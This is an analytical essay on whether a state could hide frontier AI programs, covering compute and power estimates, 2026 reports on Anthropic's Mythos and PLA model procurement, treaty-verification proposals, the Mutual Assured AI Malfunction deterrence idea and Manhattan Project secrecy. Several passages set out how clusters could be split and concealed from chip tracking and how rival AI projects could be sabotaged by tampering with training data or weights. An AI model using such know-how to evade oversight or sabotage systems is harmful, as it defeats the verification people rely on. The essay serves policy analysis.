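# Can a state keep its most powerful AI systems secret?

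## What a state would have to hide, and from whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Private companies build the publicly known ones: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and others in China. These companies sell access to their models or let people download them, so governments, journalists and competitors can judge fairly well how good the models are. A state could instead build its strongest AI in a *hidden program*, meaning a state-run or state-directed effort whose models nobody publishes, sells or openly releases.

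Governments set export controls, defense budgets and negotiating positions partly by looking at the models on the market. They can learn little from those models about what a state can do if it can keep its *decisive systems* secret. These are systems able to shift the military or economic balance between states. A model that could break the encryption on a rival's military communications would probably qualify, but a translation model on an air base's internal network would not, however secret it was.

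Outsiders learn about models through *public channels*: chatbots, paid connections for programmers, downloads, research papers and published tests. These channels can narrow even if no one sets up a secret laboratory. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had previously published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. An executive order of June 2 had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic spying and code-breaking, and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. If the reports were right, testing would continue but the public would see less of the results.

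### The secrets and the audiences

A state with a hidden program may want to conceal that the program exists, how large it is, how capable its models are, or what it uses them for. If one of these facts becomes known, the others can still stay secret.

The groups a state would want to hide this from also have different sources of information. The public, including the press and independent researchers, has commercial satellite photographs, government tenders, job listings and whatever insiders reveal. Rival intelligence services have all of that, plus intercepted messages, hacking and spies. Treaty inspectors would have a legal right to enter the buildings their treaty covers, but no treaty now in force gives anyone such a right over AI.

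An AI capability can stay secret even when the companies developing it are well known, as an episode from 2026 shows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. The conversations had begun in the summer, and the public heard nothing for months.

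An AI system kept secret from the public may not be secret from Beijing. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the work, and the companies handle their own security. H.R. McMaster, a former US national security advisor, argued in Defense One (2026) that American counterintelligence had fallen behind because the campaign against terrorism after September 2001 drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. The standard warning is the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb out of the newspapers while Soviet agents worked inside the project.

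China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertises much of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA had published openly in 2023 and 2024. Anyone who reads Chinese can learn from these requests what PLA units hope to do with AI, but not how much of it works or on what scale. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, says that the documents it draws on are not enough to assess how widely the PLA uses American chips, and give only a limited view of the PLA's offensive hacking.

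Similarly, inspectors who counted every chip at a declared site would know how much computing power the state had there, but not how good the models were or whether an intelligence agency was already using them.

### What building a frontier model takes

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text and computer code, until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks correctly. The amount of arithmetic all this training takes largely determines what a state's AI program must buy.

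The arithmetic runs on specialized *chips* working in parallel. Analysts usually compare chip stocks in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a data-center chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a chip a third as fast counts as roughly a third of an H100e. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, so counting in H100e overstates the capability of hardware with little memory or slow links.

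A rough formula connects chips to training:

total operations = number of H100e × 10^15 × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s for work on electromagnetic and infrared modeling with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion weights and a smaller one from Alibaba. Sixteen H100s are plenty for running such models, since 70 billion weights at two bytes each come to 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s. But they are far too few to train a frontier model. Chips in a training run often reach around 40 percent of their peak speed, and at that rate sixteen H100s complete about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, which would take the sixteen chips about fifty years.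 A training run a hundred times larger than that threshold, finished in three months, takes about 320,000 H100e.

The amount of *power* needed depends on the chips. An H100, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 320,000 of them need around 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would need less power for the same work, but still a lot.

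*Researchers* are harder to count. A large training run takes much know-how that people pick up by having done one before, and most of those people work for a handful of companies. Some of the *data* are free, such as public text and code, but developers also need expensive data: examples written by experts, tasks that a computer can grade, and records of what users asked and whether they were satisfied. Developers also need *testing*, using standard benchmarks and teams of specialists who try to make the model fail. A commercial developer usually also has millions of customers who find the remaining faults for free.

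A state may have plenty of one of these but little of another. The US House Select Committee on China says China has some of the best AI engineers in the world but still cannot make frontier chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. China may therefore have more need to hide its chip purchases than its hiring.

### Four ways to organize the work

The most literal form of a hidden program is an **unacknowledged state laboratory**, where the state builds its own data center, hires its own staff and admits to neither. The state would have no innocent explanation for the power lines, the chip orders or the researchers who suddenly stop publishing, so it would have to invent a cover story for each or keep it from being noticed.

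A **front organization** is a body with a real or pretended civilian purpose that conceals secret work, as the Soviet agency Biopreparat did for biological weapons. It gives the state a cover story in advance, since a national weather institute or a cloud-computing firm has good reason to buy thousands of chips. Its existence and perhaps its size can be public, but the state must hide the secret work and keep enough genuine civilian work going for the front to be believable.

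**Classified work inside a known company** needs still less construction, because the company already has the chips, electricity and people. A small group with security clearances trains or adapts models for the state while the rest of the staff continues its usual work. Managers can use compartmentalization, giving each worker only the knowledge their task requires. China has a policy that moves in this direction. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes how Beijing has pushed the PLA and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with civilian firms. A foreign observer could see the company but would have to guess what fraction of its computing power served the military.

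The last arrangement is **a company's model withheld for state use**. A company trains a model in the normal course of business, and the state keeps it off the market and uses it. Almost all the work happens in the open, so only the finished model has to be hidden. Its absence from the market need not raise suspicion, because companies routinely hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones. This arrangement counts as a hidden program if the state directs the effort and nothing from it ever reaches the market, but not if the company withholds the model on its own judgment, whether out of caution or for commercial reasons.

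### The public record of 2026

The best-documented case of restricted use concerns Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the first version, Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it to about 40 chosen organizations, 12 of which it named. The NSA was among the unnamed ones, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though its parent, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk at the time. The model's existence was public, but the NSA's use of it was secret at first and became known by April 19.

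At the end of April, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had Mythos, but the agency that defends civilian networks did not (Axios, *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). The NSA reportedly tested the model on Microsoft software (Curry, *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, 2026). On June 11, Senator Mark Warner revealed more sensitive tests at an open hearing. Citing the NSA's director, he said Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours.

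Officials soon gave a less dramatic account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, Associated Press, 2026) cites an official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that does not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) relays a similar correction from The Economist's defense editor, who said a US official had told him that Warner misunderstood the director and that the work was a controlled exercise to test the security of internal networks. This account is more specific and probably closer to the truth, though it too rests on anonymous officials. The public knows that the tests took place, but only roughly how well the model did.

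Later that month, some NSA analysts lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, because the administration had put export controls on Anthropic. Defense One reports that the agency might still have had earlier versions under prior arrangements, and the administration later lifted the restrictions. The episode is weak evidence that the NSA had no equally good model of its own, because an agency with one would have had less to lose from such a dispute.

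"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not disclose whether the NSA had any unreleased system. "Access" could mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. The difference matters for secrecy because a company can monitor its own service but may be unable to see how a copy is used on a government network.

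Under the June executive order, developers can show the government qualifying models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. VandeHei writes that the government goes further in practice. He says the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models or his sources. If he is right, the US government has moved some way toward the withheld-model arrangement, though it may not use the models it blocks.

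The main new document on China is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released on November 20. It is mainly about American business. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the inquiry dealt with Chinese open-weight models in American consumer products. Anyone can download the weights of such models and run them on their own machines. An annex covers Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

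The military part draws on procurement records. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), from the news agency IANS, describes records going back at least to October 2024, when a notice requested Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. A request in May listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, all to run on an internal network with no internet connection. On July 2 a notice requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records. On July 10 another specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice ground for hacking and defense, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." McFaul and Bresnick had found the same two phrases in a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province.

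These requests are evidence of demand for the models, but the committees pointed to no real operation that had relied on DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August, and concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visits were a sign of a channel between the unit and the company. IANS notes that the report contains no account of what the visitors discussed. The visits are the strongest evidence in the record of classified work inside a known company, but that evidence is weak.

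The American and Chinese record of 2026 shows restricted and classified use of models that companies built, but it does not show a secret frontier laboratory. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the government are developing China's most capable models. Their judgment deserves weight because they have read thousands of PLA procurement documents, but the PLA chose to publish those documents. A unit that needs help with medical records would order DeepSeek even if a closed institute had a better model, because compartmentalization would keep the unit from knowing about it. The House committees took classified briefings and put some of their material in a classified annex, so their unclassified report contains only part of what Washington knows.

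## Four views on whether it can be done

There is no public evidence of a secret frontier laboratory, either because nobody has built one or because somebody has hidden one well. Which is more likely depends on how hard such a laboratory is to hide, and the people who have studied this disagree. Most of them came to the question from other work, such as mapping data centers, designing inspections for possible future treaties, or writing scenarios of the next fifteen years. They often have different programs in mind when they judge whether one could stay secret.

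### Too big to hide

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* makes the fullest case for this view. The research group published it in November 2025, alongside a database of large American sites. Its argument begins with the scale of AI development. The computing power behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, needs about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as Seattle, and more land than 450 soccer fields. Epoch AI estimates that the campus will cost $32 billion and take around two years to build.

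The heat from AI chips is also hard to hide. The chips sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly, and one standard cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it out of the building to chillers or cooling towers. These have to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them, and analysts can measure them to estimate the site's power use.

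Construction also takes thousands of people from many firms (Abilene had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025), and nobody can vet them all. Epoch AI calls the popular comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt" because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues against proposals for a US government project in a desert compound, because satellites would easily observe it. It adds, in a passage on export controls, that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers.

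The weakness of this case is that its evidence comes from companies that weren't hiding their data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that its analysts checked satellite images against building permits and company announcements, and a state that wanted secrecy would publish neither. The 13 sites in the database held about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 15 percent of the 15 million that customers worldwide had received by late 2025. Most of the rest was presumably in ordinary places that the group had not mapped yet, but that is still a lot of computing power to leave unlocated when hardly anyone is trying to hide it.

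Finding a site also doesn't show what happens inside it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group as cautioning that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals to rent chips from firms such as Oracle and Amazon are sometimes secret.

### Small enough to hide in pieces

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine that the United States and China have signed a treaty limiting AI and that one of them is determined to cheat. They advise inspectors to track chips rather than look for data centers, because a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips.

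A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts, so the chips could go into a building that has drawn that much power for years. The chips don't look unusual, and some H100s run on air cooling. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise any remaining difference in cooling equipment. For power, they point out that the US Navy has at least 100 ship reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

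A cluster this small cannot train a frontier model alone, so the argument also depends on *distributed training*, in which distant sites work on one model. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on a share of the data, and regularly exchanges corrections to the weights with the other sites. Google trained its early Gemini models this way across several data centers. Researchers have since found ways to exchange corrections less often, so slower connections are enough. Scher and Thiergart give the example of replacing one site of 100,000 H100s with twenty sites of 5,000 each. They argue that a government set on breaking a treaty would pay for this even if splitting the work made training 30 percent more expensive.

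Their example is small for late 2026. A three-month run of 10^27 operations needs 320,000 H100e, which would fill 64 clusters of 5,000, or 83 if splitting the run adds 30 percent to the hardware needed. If, for illustration, a rival had a 2 percent chance of finding any given cluster, independently of the others, the chance that it would find none of the 83 would be 0.98^83, or about 19 percent. Finding one cluster would not necessarily expose the rest, especially if it looks like any other server hall. But a state that divides its program into small sites has many more sites to protect.

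Scher and Thiergart add that the state can hide its clusters "if they have the chips to begin with." They would rather watch the factories that make advanced AI chips, because there are fewer than twenty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) similarly uses production records to estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million chips. It considers a facility of 100,000 H100 equivalents difficult to conceal, but cannot rule out even one that large with full confidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using inspections, infrared images and the records of firms that supply data centers with other parts, but expects inspectors to struggle with strictly secured sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

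All of this concerns training, but a program also has to discover better methods, and that work is easier to hide. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that AI research appears harder to detect than past weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them. The main evidence is an earlier study of the innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

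The same paper contains much of the case against. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations varies with scale. A secret institute could do its early research unnoticed, but it would then need many chips to find out which of its ideas were any good. It would also have to recruit from a small pool. Scher thinks it reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people do work relevant to the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to concentrate on. Whistleblowers come first among eight ways to uncover or prevent covert projects.

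### Hidden, but behind

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so the forecasters had to work out how much either could cheat without being caught.

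Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, summarizes the reasoning. The two governments could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the visibility of large sites, because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. They would move these chips, and send all new ones, to licensed data centers where each side's auditors could watch the other's work. The forecasters calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent or so would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The plan is to solve the main safety problems before then. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise write that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

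The plan relies on algorithms being easier to steal than chips. According to one reply in the discussion under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. The plan therefore lets the licensed projects advance mainly by adding chips, and holds back the discovery of better algorithms.

Readers in that discussion also quote the group's estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent confidence range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100e, not accounting for the chance that someone later finds the project. These figures imply a world stock of more than 100 million H100e at the start of the deal, compared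 with about 15 million in late 2025.

A program with 1.5 million H100e is very large by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI expected the most powerful data center of the year, xAI's Colossus 2, to have 1.4 million. At 40 percent of peak speed, the program could complete 10^27 operations in under three weeks, about twice what Epoch AI estimates went into Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. It would be far behind the licensed projects but could still be dangerous. The trailing program loses if the balance between states depends on who has more and better AI, but if the balance depends on one fixed task, such as breaking a particular encryption system, a program can be years behind and still succeed, provided its rival hasn't yet switched to something stronger.

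The treaty is also the only reason the cheater's share is small. Without one, nobody would audit the known sites, and a state could give its hidden program a much larger part of its own chips. Its competitors would also move faster, since no agreement would limit them. The figure of more than a decade is therefore not a forecast for a world like that of December 2026.

The most serious objection is that training a dangerous AI may come to require little hardware. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic-grade hardware is enough, deals between governments that distrust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement similarly argued that if both governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. Another commenter thought a sudden discovery of this kind unlikely, because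 around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many on the forecasting team had different intuitions about how covert projects would fare, and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### Hiding only the model

The least demanding kind of secrecy is the withheld-model arrangement, which hides only the finished model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) study *internal deployment*, the use of a model only inside the organization that built it. They argue that the most advanced systems will exist first inside their developers. The most valuable use of such a system may be AI research, which is the scarcest and most expensive labor these companies use. The leading company would then get better systems, which would do better research, and its lead would grow. It would have less reason to sell access to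 its best model, and it may keep some systems internal for as long as it uses them.

Stix and colleagues are writing about companies. In a footnote, they say that companies may merge with future government projects and that many of the same concerns would remain. If a state directed the companies' work and kept the results off the market, it would have a hidden program without needing to disguise chillers or smuggle chips, and it could start from the best model in the country.

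The argument is based more on incentives than on observation. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, the public knows very little about how companies use models internally. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is only a partial example, because its existence was public.

A rival may have better information than the public. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the advisory firm Gladstone AI of what a US project would need, warns that the country could end up with hardware and software that the Chinese Communist Party has compromised, and with laboratories that for "cultural and economic reasons" cannot adopt the necessary security. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports the study's view that attackers could steal models from today's top data centers or disable the sites for months at relatively low cost, and that the same is likely true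 of advanced sites still under construction, including Stargate.

*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends a new data center with security built in from the start, along with counterintelligence operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. The study warns that essential infrastructure takes years to obtain. A purpose-built site would protect the model from spies better than an existing company, which offers good cover but weak security. But it would be harder to hide, because it requires a large construction project, which Epoch AI thinks satellites and builders would reveal.

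### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, centers on an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, so it matters a great deal whether they can find the project. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each nuclear power held back because the other could destroy it in return.

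Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have strong reasons to stop a state that is close to building superintelligence. The state might lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country, or it might keep control and so may be able to dominate them. They also think sabotage is easy enough that rivals could do it, so each state would expect it and refrain from an all-out attempt. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think AI superpowers are already in this situation, though it needs care to remain stable.

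Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. Spies first learn where a project is and how it works. Insiders they have bribed or blackmailed can then tamper with the training data or the weights, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The victim may blame a bug, because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, which might take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and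 disloyal insiders.

How well MAIM works against a hidden program depends on what is hidden. To attack the program with missiles, a rival must know where it is, and to hack it, the rival must get into the right network. To threaten the state's other assets, the rival needs to know only that the program exists and who runs it. A state could therefore escape MAIM for as long as it kept the program's existence secret, but hiding only the buildings would not be enough.

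When a known company has a secret model, by contrast, its rivals know where the data centers are but not whether they have reason to attack, so they may wait too long or disable a site that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to prevent such mistakes. They propose, for example, letting AI systems examine a site's code and report only whether the site is building a destabilizing model. They add that this could help in a far future when AI development is less centralized or needs less computing power, implicitly conceding that satellites may not always be enough.

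They are also confident that espionage would work, writing that at most companies a spy needs only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. That may be true of a commercial laboratory, but a state laboratory that banned both would be harder to penetrate.

### Where the views conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement about data centers is about their size. Scher and Thiergart call 100,000 H100s in one place a large and likely detectable quantity, and Epoch AI accepts that small sites are easy to miss. It is still unclear whether a frontier training run can be split across many small sites. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep training mostly in single data centers for two more years, since that may be cheaper and there are fewer connections to fail. But those companies aren't trying to hide their training, and a government that was would accept more expense and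 trouble. As evidence that training can be split up, Scher and Thiergart relied mainly on small academic experiments and on Google, which had linked a few large sites with its own fast network. Neither source shows that eighty small sites could train a frontier model together.

The AI Futures Project and the advocates of chip tracking agree that a determined state could hide some chips, but the AI Futures Project doubts that these would be enough to keep up. Its conclusion conflicts more directly with *AI Behind Closed Doors*. A program on diverted chips falls behind because nearly all the world's chips are somewhere else, but a leading company's internal model runs on those other chips. *Plan A* addresses this by putting auditors inside the known sites. Without them, the argument that a state loses its lead by working in secret applies much more to secret laboratories than to secret models.

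The views also concern different observers. Epoch AI considers what outsiders can learn from photographs and public documents, Scher and Thiergart consider what treaty inspectors could establish, and Gladstone AI considers what Chinese intelligence might steal.

### The four cruxes

Most of what is left turns on four cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change which view is right.

**How much computing power does a decisive system need?** Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 320,000 H100e now would take about 36,000 in two years, or seven or eight clusters of 5,000. Over the same two years, fivefold annual growth would make the largest training runs 25 times bigger. Reaching a fixed level of capability would therefore get easier for a hidden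 program, while matching the frontier would get harder. Measuring the computing power needed to reproduce older models would show whether the threefold rate still holds, but not which level of capability is decisive.

**Can a state hide that much?** Smugglers can clearly get chips past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Smuggling chips in doesn't show that a state could hide them and their power supply from an intelligence service. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that a US national project could gather about 27 million H100e, far above the ceiling on hidden clusters in *How to Catch a GPU*. A fair test of detection would have analysts search satellite images for data centers known only to the testers, without permits or press releases to help.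 Finding undisguised sites would still be little evidence that analysts could find actively concealed ones.

**How many people must know, and for how long?** Thousands of construction workers may spend two years on a building without learning what it is for, so the number of people who understand the program matters more than the number on its payroll. If a hidden program really needs more than a decade, as *Plan A* calculates, its researchers have that long to quit, quarrel or defect. Automation could shrink the group that must know. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Useful evidence includes the staffing of past secret programs and the number of people a frontier laboratory still needs once AI does most of its research.

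**Can a model become decisive without outside users or visible use?** Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and none of it would require a customer. A laboratory could test part of this by measuring how much faster its research goes with an unreleased model. Turning better research into military power is harder to hide, though a cyberweapon can stay on a server until its owner uses it. They also raise the possibility of a missile shield strong enough to stop a nuclear counterattack, which would need interceptors, radars and test flights, all of which rivals could watch.

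## What Manhattan Project secrecy protected and what got out

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual precedent for a secret AI effort. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, counted the project's workers from its own personnel records in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was so high that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of American spending on the war and around $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

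Most of these people built or ran two industrial sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

### How the Army kept it quiet

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, wrote to President Roosevelt about the bomb in March 1942. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) names only five people who were discussing policy on it: the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, the chemist James Conant and Bush himself. Roosevelt replied two days later, demanding "absolute secrecy." Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence.

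General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, relied on compartmentalization, and most workers had no idea what they were making. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalls asking about the work at his job interview and learning only that it was secret. The project's official name, the Manhattan Engineer District, was deliberately dull and followed the Army's practice of naming engineer districts after places. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr traveled as "Nicholas Baker," and agents followed him.

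The government also asked newspapers and radio stations not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, heavy water, uranium and a long list of other subjects. The request itself risked exposing the project, because it went to 11,000 weekly papers, among others, and any editor who read the list could guess what the government was working on. By September 1944 the project's staff had counted 77 violations, according to the website Flying Cars and Food Pills. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, reprints the worst one, a March 1944 *Cleveland Press* article called "Forbidden City." Its author had stumbled on Los Alamos during a vacation and described a mystery town run by a "2nd Einstein."

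Congress was harder to manage because it had to fund the project. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, explained that he had drawn on the budget of the Army's engineers and on a general fund called "Expediting Production." When he needed more, he told a few members in closed sessions that the project was important and declined to answer most questions. By February 1945, members were growing restless. Their constituents had told them about the huge sites and the rumors of waste, and the War Department had already turned away a Senate committee, led by Harry Truman, that wanted to visit Hanford.

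Representative Albert Engel of Michigan wrote to the secretary of war that scientists had reportedly sold the president on "breaking down the atom," and that a barrel of the product would supposedly destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. This was more or less the project's central secret, but Engel thought it far-fetched, suspected waste, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and Engel eventually backed down. Wellerstein points out that the project's leaders had reason to fear Congress more than Germany, because Congress could have cut off the money, while the Germans probably couldn't have stopped the project even if they had learned of it.

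### Who found out

The head of wartime censorship called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war." History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts this with Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Both are partly right, because most of the public and the workforce didn't know, but plenty of people in the capital had heard something.

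The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Most were careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Southern clergymen who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The basic science had been public before the war, so people could talk about atomic bombs without knowing any secrets.

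Germany did not grasp what the Americans were doing. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian recounts how German physicists in British custody heard about Hiroshima on the radio while hidden microphones recorded them. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first thought some dilettante had fooled the Americans. American secrecy may explain only part of this, since a government that doubts a weapon is feasible has less reason to look for a rival's. Germany had decided not to build a bomb, and Heisenberg was unclear about how much material one would need. Historians still argue about why.

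The Soviet Union learned a great deal through spies, starting before the Manhattan Project began. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in London, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Holloway says Moscow did nothing with it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that information this good was a trap.

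The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He told the Soviets that plutonium atoms often split on their own, which would make a simple bomb go off too early. The solution was *implosion*, in which explosives around the plutonium squeeze it inward very quickly. Theodore Hall, who had joined Los Alamos at 18, also told them about implosion. In June 1945 Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to them in detail, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design.

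Soviet intelligence had a date for the first American test, but it was six days too early. The expected yield was 5 kilotons, less than a quarter of the real one. The Soviets knew that the program existed and much of how the bomb worked, but Holloway has seen no document showing that they knew about the plan to use it on Japan. He believes Hiroshima came as a shock to Stalin.

Knowing about the project also did not lead Stalin to match it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the small Soviet effort, wrote to Beria during the war to complain about weak support, mentioning the "colossal development of this work abroad." In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, including uranium miners.

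American security officers missed the espionage that mattered most. They read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the project's internal history from 1944, which concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos that year, and codebreakers identified him only in 1949, from Soviet cables. A state running a hidden AI program could make the same mistake, so its confidence that nobody knows is poor evidence that the program is still secret.

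### The missing papers

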